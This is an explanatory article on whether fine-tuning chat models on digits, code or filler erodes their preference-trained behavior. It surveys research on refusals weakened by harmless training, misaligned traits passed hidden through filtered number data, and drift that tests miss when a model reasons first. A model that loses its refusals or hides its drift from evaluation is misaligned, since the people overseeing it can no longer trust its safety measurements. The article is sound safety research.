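# How fine-tuning on semantically empty data erodes preference-trained behavior

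## Preference training, earlier checkpoints and data without content

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people instead of continuing their text. Its manner (how warm, how wordy, how ready to agree) and its caution (which requests it refuses) take shape late in training. One late stage, preference training, makes the responses that people or a judge favor more probable than the ones they reject. Companies and researchers often then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Much of that data has nothing to do with manner or caution, such as source code, log files or, in some experiments, strings of digits. The question is whether fine-tuning on such data still changes how the model responds to users and, if so, whether it moves the model back toward its behavior before preference training.

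### The training stages, with OLMo 2 as the example

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares how a base model and a chat model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then continues with stray news items and a search entry. The chat model, Tülu 3 405B, gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

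Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in that conversion. Developers collect prompts with target responses and train the model to raise the probability of each target, token by token. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as the result of a math problem.

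Measuring what a single training stage contributed requires checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from before and after it. Most companies publish only the last checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole series for OLMo 2, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The seven-billion-parameter (7B) version is a convenient running example.

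| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Data in that stage | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,104 prompts with target responses | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.2 | 48.6 | 94.6 |
| DPO (preference training) | about 366,700 prompts with response pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 27.9 | 56.0 | 93.7 |
| Instruct (after RLVR) | math problems and prompts with checkable constraints | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 29.1 | 56.5 | 93.3 |

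The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was a twentieth as large in the preference stage as in SFT. AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's, corrected for length. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The safety score is the average of several tests.

To build the preference data for OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues drew responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o, rather than people, rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

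Preference training nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score but slightly lowered safety, so not everything polite or careful in a chat model comes from this stage. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri even found that the DPO checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B often granted harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused, when those requests came with an instruction about format or length.

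Sycophancy, or flattery, is a similar case, and many researchers have blamed preference training for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it on three benchmarks at every public stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every checkpoint after SFT or later stages.

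These comparisons between released checkpoints show when a behavior appeared, but not how further training would change it. They do show what a return to the SFT checkpoint would look like in these families. OLMo 2 7B would lose most of its advantage on AlpacaEval but keep nearly all of its refusals, and OLMo 3 would continue to flatter users.

The phrase "earlier checkpoint" can also be ambiguous. In *Olmo 3*, which describes the next generation of Olmo models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started the chat model's SFT from a separate reasoning model's SFT checkpoint because this improved the chat model's scores. The chat model could in principle drift back to at least three earlier checkpoints: the base model, the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and its own SFT checkpoint.

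### What each stage optimizes

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts with their target responses, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds every target token probable. Fine-tuning on digits or code normally uses this same loss with different text in $\mathcal{D}$.

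Preference training in its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. First the developers fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that assigns each response a number, so that preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. Then they train the chat model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

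The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

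Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

with $r$ the reward and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal preference-trained model is the SFT model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives a warm reply and a curt one equal probability, the warm one earns 0.2 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal model then favors the warm reply by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1. Undoing preference training would mean shrinking that factor back to 1.

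Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, which removes the need for a separate reward model. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the model finds a response more probable than the reference model does. The loss is then

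$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y^{+}) - h_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ holds triples of a prompt, a preferred response $y^{+}$ and a rejected response $y^{-}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are 0 and the bracketed term is $\log\tfrac12$ for every pair. Each step then raises the probability of $y^{+}$ and lowers that of $y^{-}$, most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Tülu 3, whose recipe OLMo 2 adapts, used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response to counter judges' preference for long answers (*Tulu 3*, 2024).

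DPO has no separate KL term, but $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ serve the same purpose within the ratios in its loss. With either method, the loss ties the model to the SFT checkpoint only during preference training. The SFT loss above contains neither $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ nor a reward, so when someone fine-tunes the finished model on digits, nothing in the loss keeps it near the SFT checkpoint or favors the preferred responses. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that developers of several 2026 models for tool use, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, ran even the reinforcement learning stage without a KL penalty to a reference model.

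### Digits, code and filler

Semantically empty data is training text whose content has no bearing on the behavior under measurement. If that behavior is refusing harmful requests or flattering the user, all three of these qualify:

- A digit continuation. The prompt asks for more three-digit numbers after 718, 204, 533, and the target response is "391, 860, 127".
- A routine function:

```python
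def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

- A filler sentence. "The second shelf holds eleven boxes of envelopes."

The definition is deliberately relative to the behavior being measured. The digit data is not empty if the experimenter measures answer length or formatting, because every target is one short, unformatted line and the model learns to produce such lines. Similarly, code is not empty in a test of coding style, and a thousand friendly answers to gardening questions are not empty in a test of warmth, because each answer is an example of warmth even though none discusses it.

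Digits that a language model wrote carry statistical traces of that model, in which numbers it favored and in what order, even if a reader would find no content in them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, discard every completion that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. This filter removes words but does not change which numbers the model chose.

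Many of the experiments do not update all of a model's weights. They use a LoRA adapter, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model computes with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the reward.) Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W_0$ frozen. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. In OLMo 2 7B, where the hidden size is 4,096, a square matrix of that size has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Freezing $W_0$ does not protect the behavior stored in it, because every response passes through the sum. What it does guarantee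 is a way back, since removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly.

### Reversion, drift and transmission

Suppose someone fine-tunes the DPO checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B on digits, and its AlpacaEval score falls from 27.9 to 20 (the 20 is invented for illustration). The drop could have three quite different causes.

The change could be reversion, meaning a move toward the behavior of a specified earlier checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint scored 10.2, so the model has moved somewhat less than half of the way back to it. This share is the reversion fraction used later. A claim that a model reverted has no definite meaning unless it names the earlier checkpoint, and its strength depends on which checkpoint it names.

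The fall could equally be undirected drift. Drift is any change in behavior after further training, and most ways of disturbing a network make its answers worse, so a damaged model would also lose on AlpacaEval without otherwise resembling the SFT checkpoint. Sycophancy scores have the same weakness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a control experiment that added random or label-shuffled vectors to the internal activations of OLMo 3 checkpoints, and judged sycophancy fell in eight of ten cases. The experiment steered the models while they ran and involved no further training, but it shows that a push in an arbitrary direction can reduce sycophancy.

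Behaviors are more informative when damage and reversion predict opposite results, as they do for refusal of the harmful requests with a formatting instruction. A model reverting to the SFT checkpoint should refuse more of these requests, whereas a model that is only losing its caution should refuse fewer.

The remaining possibility is trait transmission, also called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs that never mention it. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher begins to name cats as its favorite animal. The student's behavior moves toward the teacher's, which need not resemble that of an earlier student checkpoint. Experimenters therefore also train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to see what the fine-tuning does by itself. Transmission and reversion can coincide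 when the teacher is the student's own SFT checkpoint, because moving toward the teacher then also moves the student back toward its earlier behavior.

That a behavior can move at all under digit training is no mystery. Let $b(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model refuses some harmful request. One small step of gradient descent on the digit loss $\mathcal{L}$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes it by approximately

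$$\Delta b \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta b \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and nothing in ordinary training makes them perpendicular. The same matrices process the digits and the request, so minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ changes weights that refusal and flattery depend on, even though no term of $\mathcal{L}$ involves either behavior.

Many settings of the weights give the same loss on the digits, and the resulting models can differ in whether they refuse or comply and in whether they flatter or criticize bluntly. If fine-tuned models nevertheless tend to end up nearer the SFT checkpoint than they would by chance, something other than the digit loss must explain the direction, perhaps how preference training changed the weights or which model wrote the digits.

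## How to measure a return to an earlier checkpoint

A test for reversion compares three models: the earlier checkpoint, the preference-trained checkpoint, and the preference-trained checkpoint after further training. All three answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the same judge scores their answers. If the developer has not published the SFT checkpoint, an experimenter can measure drift but cannot show a return to that stage.

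### The reversion fraction

Let $s_{\text{before}}$ be the preference-trained model's score on some behavior before further training, $s_{\text{after}}$ its score afterwards, and $s_{\text{early}}$ the score of the earlier checkpoint. The reversion fraction is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{early}}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT checkpoint answers warmly on 40% of test prompts, the DPO checkpoint on 80%, and the DPO checkpoint on 70% after training on digits. The reversion fraction is then $R = (80-70)/(80-40) = 0.25$, so digit training closed a quarter of the gap. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model scores like the earlier checkpoint. A value above 1 means it has gone past that checkpoint, and a value below 0 means it has moved further away. If the base model answered warmly on 10% of prompts, the same ten-point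 fall would give a reversion fraction of 0.14 toward the base model.

The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small, so we can't use a behavior that preference training barely changed to test for reversion, however important that behavior is. Preference training changed OLMo 2 7B's safety score by only 0.9 points, so a one-point error would look like complete reversion or an equally large move the other way. On AlpacaEval, where the gap is 17.7 points, the same error shifts the fraction by only 0.06.

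### Several behaviors at once

A single score cannot distinguish reversion from damage that moves the score in the same direction. The table below also uses invented percentages. Models A and B are copies of the DPO checkpoint that received different further training, and both have a reversion fraction of 0.25 on warmth.

| Behavior (invented percentages) | SFT | DPO | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
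| Warm replies | 40 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Refusal of harmful requests with a formatting instruction | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Refusal of the same requests without the instruction | 95 | 93 | 93 | 75 |

The two refusal rows follow the pattern in OLMo 2 7B, where the SFT and DPO checkpoints differed on harmful requests with a formatting instruction. Goodfire found that both checkpoints refused when it removed that instruction. Reversion should therefore leave the last row almost unchanged, while a general loss of caution should lower both rows.

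To use all the rows together, write $\mathbf{d}$ for the vector of changes after further training and $\mathbf{g}$ for the vector of gaps from the DPO to the SFT checkpoint. Here $\mathbf{g} = (-40, +40, +2)$, while $\mathbf{d}$ is $(-10, +10, 0)$ for Model A and $(-10, -10, -18)$ for Model B. Two numbers compare them:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{d},\mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}.$$

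$R_{\text{all}}$ measures how far the model has moved along the line back to the SFT checkpoint. With only one behavior, it equals the reversion fraction. The cosine measures how much of the total movement lies along that line. Model A has $R_{\text{all}} = 0.25$ and a cosine of 1.00, so it has moved a quarter of the way back and in no other direction. Model B has $R_{\text{all}} = -0.01$ and a cosine of $-0.03$. It changed more than Model A did, but not toward the SFT checkpoint.

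A noisy behavior can dominate this comparison, so it helps to divide each change and each gap by the standard error of that behavior's score. Related behaviors also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found directions for seven traits in models' internal activations. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tended to point one way, and those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence the other. If behavioral scores cluster similarly, seven matching changes could mostly reflect a single shift.

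Two models with matching scores can also still differ. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on one dataset and then trained it in the opposite direction until its behavior score returned to its starting value. The model still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the original model did. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model and −1.041 in a model that had taken 1,024 steps on the data and then returned to the starting score. Their second round of training targeted the behavior directly, so this is not a test of empty data, but it shows that a reversion fraction describes behavior on the test prompts and can't establish that the model itself has returned to its earlier state.

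Comparing weights instead of behavior does not solve the problem. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that DPO produced weight updates with the same shape and directions whether the preference labels were real or half of them were swapped. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared updates with the direction in weight space that most steeply raises a measure of misalignment. A first training step on harmless chat was closer to that direction than were the complete updates that had made models broadly misaligned.

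### Controls

The easiest control is to run the untouched preference-trained model on the whole test twice. Any difference between its two scores is noise, and a fine-tuned model's score has to differ from the original's by more than that to count as a change. The fine-tuned model needs repeated samples too, because fine-tuning can make answers less stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and counted how many distinct positions they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held about 1.06 effective positions per question, while narrow fine-tuning multiplied the number by 1.1 to 2.3 in the models tested.

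Several training runs with different random seeds are just as necessary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B, after four passes through the instruction dataset Dolly, fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. With seed noise that large, a ten-point change like the fall in warmth above would be weak evidence of a real effect if it came from a single run.

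The amount of training has to match as well. Fraser and colleagues point out that training for the same number of passes over two datasets of different sizes results in different numbers of weight updates. Digit lines are also much shorter than code files, so an experimenter comparing them should match the number of tokens as well as steps.

Finally, the measurement should be repeated with different kinds of filler. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compared Wikipedia, code and scrambled text with the same amount of training, and recommends testing any claim about alignment against a fine-tune without alignment content. If digits, code and encyclopedia text all move a model toward its SFT checkpoint, the cause is unlikely to be specific to any one of them. Digits should be tested in four versions, generated by the model itself, its SFT checkpoint, an unrelated model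 and a random number generator, because numbers can carry traits of the model that wrote them.

Training a model on its own output shows how much the fine-tuning procedure itself contributes to the change in behavior. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then fine-tuned it on those answers. The resulting model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than one trained on the original answers with the same questions and settings. The original answers were ordinary instruction data with the safety questions removed, so the experiment tested benign fine-tuning, not fine-tuning on digits or filler.

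### Collapsed answers, templates and averages

A model fine-tuned only on digits may answer a harmful request with digits. A judge that checks only for refusals will count this as compliance, and in a model family whose preference training added refusals, the error would look like a return to the earlier checkpoint. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) documents this problem in models fine-tuned on quizzes with one-letter or one-word answers. The models answered safety questions the same way, and the automatic judge LlamaGuard rated many of the single-character answers unsafe.

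*Conditional misalignment* (2026) filters answers in a way that would suit digit training. One judge scores alignment, another scores coherence, and in several experiments a third labels answers that are only code. The researchers discard code and incoherent text before they compute a misalignment rate. But if 60 of 100 answers turn into numbers and are discarded, the score rests on the other 40, which may come from unrepresentative prompts, so researchers should report the discarded share with the score.

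The chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is and often includes a system prompt, can alone change the result. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral chat model on school math problems and tested it on harmful requests using a template with a safety prompt. The model complied with 7.69% of the requests after training with that same template, but with only 2.12% or 0.77% after training with one of two others. An experimenter who changes the template between training and testing could therefore miss most of the damage.

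Averages can hide reversion completely. In the invented table, Model A's three changes average exactly zero, although the model has gone a quarter of the way back to the earlier checkpoint. Opposite shifts are common in practice. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned versions of two models with their originals and found that the size and direction of the change varied by category. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that SFT on new tasks changed some measures of alignment much more than others.

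### Kaplan's calibrated test

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines many of these controls and measures how small a change its test can detect. The main test measures self-interest by checking whether a model declines options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. It uses 30 questions, each in six wordings. A second test of the same size checks whether the model accepts human oversight, and a smaller one checks whether it refuses harmful requests.

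The first step is a null test, in which every model answers every question twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance. Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

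When a test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan used the noise to compute the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. On harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. More questions would improve precision far more than a better judge, since most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

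Kaplan mainly compares each model with the one fine-tuned on 0% harmful answers, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. This also subtracts any effect of fine-tuning itself, which a test of empty data needs to measure, so a study of reversion should be careful about using the same reference. Compared with the unmodified models, refusal rates on harmful requests after training on correct medical advice were 19 points lower in Llama and 31 points lower in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan labels these comparisons exploratory, and they come from a control arm. Without the models' SFT checkpoints, they show that behavior drifted but can't show that it returned to an earlier state.

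The most important result for other experiments is that the measured drop in self-interest depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice scored only 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the reference, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30.4 points lower. Readings of its internal activations had also moved most of the way toward those of the model trained on 100% harmful advice.

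In a separate experiment, letting the model use up to only 256 reasoning tokens hid most of the shift, reducing the drop at 75% harmful advice from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, though this is less certain. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it. Digit continuations contain no reasoning either, so if this explanation is correct, a model trained on them could move toward an earlier checkpoint and still look unchanged when tested with reasoning on.

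### Separating general drift from trait transmission

When a language model wrote the digits, the experimenter also has to separate reversion from trait transmission. A confusion matrix does this by comparing students of several teachers. Each row is a student trained on one teacher's numbers, each column is a trait, and each cell is the change in that trait from the model before it was trained on the numbers. In this invented example, the three teachers favor cats, owls and foxes, and each cell shows the percentage-point change in how often the student names that animal as its favorite.

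| Student of the | Cat | Owl | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat teacher | +10 | +1 | 0 |
| owl teacher | +6 | +5 | 0 |
| fox teacher | +6 | +1 | +4 |

An experimenter with only the cat teacher would report a transmission effect of 10 points. The other rows show that students of any teacher name cats 6 points more often, which leaves 4 points for transmission. A linear model does the same calculation for a full experiment:

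$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the change in trait $j$ in student $i$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is student $i$'s tendency to score higher or lower on every trait, and $b_j$ is trait $j$'s tendency to rise or fall in all students. $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures transmission and equals 4 in the example. The useful part for measuring reversion is $\mu + b_j$, the change that students share whichever teacher they had. If the columns are behaviors that preference training altered, these shared changes form the vector $\mathbf{d}$ to compare with the gaps to the SFT checkpoint.

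Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar separation with pairs of runs. Their students do not imitate a teacher's text. They write lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scores the lists, which serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. Each run has a partner that starts from the same weights and prompts but has a judge that prefers a different animal. Let $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_E$ be the changes in the two students' preference for the first animal over the second, measured as a difference in log-probability. Then

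$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E), \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta B_T + \Delta B_E),$$

where $S$ is the part due to the judge's trait and $C$ is the movement that both students share.

Across the experiments, the shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the trait part, measured by its spread, so a single run can be misleading. For example, after training on numbers, Llama students with an elephant-loving judge moved toward elephants by 0.789 on average, which on its own would look like strong transmission. But their partners with a tiger-loving judge moved toward elephants by 0.875. The trait part was therefore −0.043, slightly in the wrong direction, and the shared movement was 0.832.

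Kim and Choi also trained students in two settings on only the part of the score that both judges shared. The trait effect disappeared, but the students moved as far from their starting point as before. Any reversion would be part of this shared movement, which the paired design cancels to isolate the trait. The shared part of the score also rewards typical-looking lists, and the experiment has no earlier checkpoint for comparison, so the shared movement is not a clean measure of reversion.

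## What training on digits, code and filler does

No published experiment seems to have taken a model with both its SFT and preference-trained checkpoints available, trained the later one on digits, routine code or filler, and compared the result's warmth, flattery and refusals with those of both checkpoints. The evidence comes instead from control models in studies of trait transmission and emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrowly harmful data). These controls get the same training without the hidden or harmful ingredient. How far a control moves from its starting point measures drift but rarely reversion, because these studies seldom include an earlier checkpoint and mostly score behaviors that preference training may never have shaped.

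The compute required does not explain the gap. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the best-known digit experiment on three open models of four to eight billion parameters. They ran about 1,094 rounds of generating data, training a student and testing it, which took about 518 GPU-hours, or roughly half an hour per round on a consumer graphics card. OLMo 2 7B is in the same size range, and all its checkpoints are public.

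### The nearest experiments

*LoX* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers safety-trained several models on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a dataset of school math word problems. These problems have nothing to do with refusal, so they count as semantically empty for this behavior. After the math training, the model with the least safety training complied with 33% of 100 harmful requests from a standard list, and the model with the most complied with 15%. A measure of how prominent the safety training remained in the weights also fell in every case.

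So harmless math can weaken refusals, and more safety training beforehand is associated with a smaller loss. But both reversion and general damage would increase compliance with harmful requests, so that score alone can't distinguish between them. Part of the loss may also come from formatting, since the chat template alone made a large difference in the Mistral experiment described earlier, which also used school math.

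Every answer in GSM8K complies with its request, so a model trained on it could refuse less because it has learned that compliance is always correct. Digit continuations have the same problem because the user asks for numbers and the target always supplies them. Plain filler text avoids this problem if the model only learns to continue the text, because there is no request to comply with. A study of refusals should therefore include plain text as well as digits.

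*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trains one checkpoint from a pretraining run on number sequences written by a different checkpoint from the same run. In the control arm, the teacher checkpoint writes the numbers before it is given a trait. This arm would test for reversion if the teacher were an SFT checkpoint and the student were its DPO successor, but the paper uses it only as a baseline to subtract when measuring trait transmission.

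### Harmless instructions weaken refusals

The main reason to expect any erosion comes from experiments with ordinary instruction data, meaning everyday questions with helpful answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) recounts early experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of adversarial prompts dropped sharply within five gradient steps of such training. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson reported that harmless examples in list format or with arithmetic weakened refusals more than other harmless examples did. This is the best historical reason to suspect digits in particular, since a digit continuation is a list of numbers. The result is only suggestive, however, because their examples were still meaningful questions and answers.

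*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether the damage comes from a few examples whose gradients happen to oppose refusal by selecting the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with alignment. Full-parameter training on them did less damage than training on 100 random examples, as the approximation for $\Delta b$ given earlier predicts. But the models still complied with more than 52% of the requests in a harmful-request benchmark, whichever alignment method they had started with. The approximation holds for one small step, and gradients that barely conflict at the start can come to conflict later, so choosing examples at the outset offers limited protection.

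Refusal rates also do not measure all of the change. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the answers GPT-4o-mini gave when it did not refuse. After training on the instruction dataset Dolly, the model sometimes produced threats and sexual insults, which the original model had not done in the same tests.

All of this is evidence of drift from fine-tuning on data with meaningful content. The examples teach a model to answer helpfully, briefly and without objection, and any of these habits could carry over to its responses to harmful requests. Data made up of digits has little such content.

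### How the digit experiments work

Most digit experiments follow *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. These experiments start from a chat model and create a teacher by giving it a trait, either through a system prompt ("You love owls") or fine-tuning. The teacher then produces data in a narrow format. For digits, it receives a few random numbers and a request for up to ten more, and a filter discards any completion with the wrong format. The student is a fresh copy of the original model trained on what remains.

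The control student trains in the same way on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues used the same procedure with code and with written reasoning on math problems, after filtering out references to the trait. When the teacher was misaligned, they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control students, whose teachers were aligned, did not.

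That null result on a safety-related behavior counts against any claim that training on filtered model output is harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence about reversion, because an SFT checkpoint would probably also decline to endorse the sort of harm these questions cover, so reverting toward it would hardly change the student's answers.

### A model's own digits change very little

The most detailed measurements come from Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They tested a method for suppressing trait transmission, a KL penalty that is strongest early in training, and their control arm measures the effects of training on neutral digits. It covers five chat models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each model for three epochs on 7,500 number sequences it had written itself,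 using a rank-8 LoRA adapter and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, and repeated every run with three seeds.

The experiment measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with a given animal when asked for its favorite, averaged over 50 wordings of the question. Across 60 cases (twelve animals and five models), the average change was +0.03 percentage points, and no case changed by more than 0.7 points. With numbers from teacher models that favored the animal in question, the average change was +3.0 points. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose probability of naming the eagle rose from 0.45% to 51.63%.

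The individual changes were also small, so the near-zero average does not hide large movements in opposite directions. Yanagisawa and colleagues did find that animals with a higher starting probability fluctuated more during training, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 60 cases. The fluctuations were still modest. By the fitted slope, the standard deviation over training would be only about 0.3 points larger for an animal that starts at 20% than for one that starts near zero.

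It is tempting to conclude that strong preferences are fragile, but simple arithmetic may explain most of the correlation. If $p$ is a probability and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, a small change $\delta z$ changes the probability by about

$$\delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta z.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for an animal at 20% and about 0.01 for one at 1%, so the same disturbance to the log-odds moves the first animal about sixteen times as far in percentage points. The factor is also small near 100%. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests could drift substantially in log-odds while its refusal rate barely changes, so a null result on such a behavior is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

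Animal preferences are a poor stand-in for safeguards, because preference training is not designed to instill them and developers would not notice if they disappeared. But measurements of these preferences are sensitive to small shifts, and they show that a standard fine-tuning run on digits, at a fairly high learning rate, can leave unrelated answers almost unchanged.

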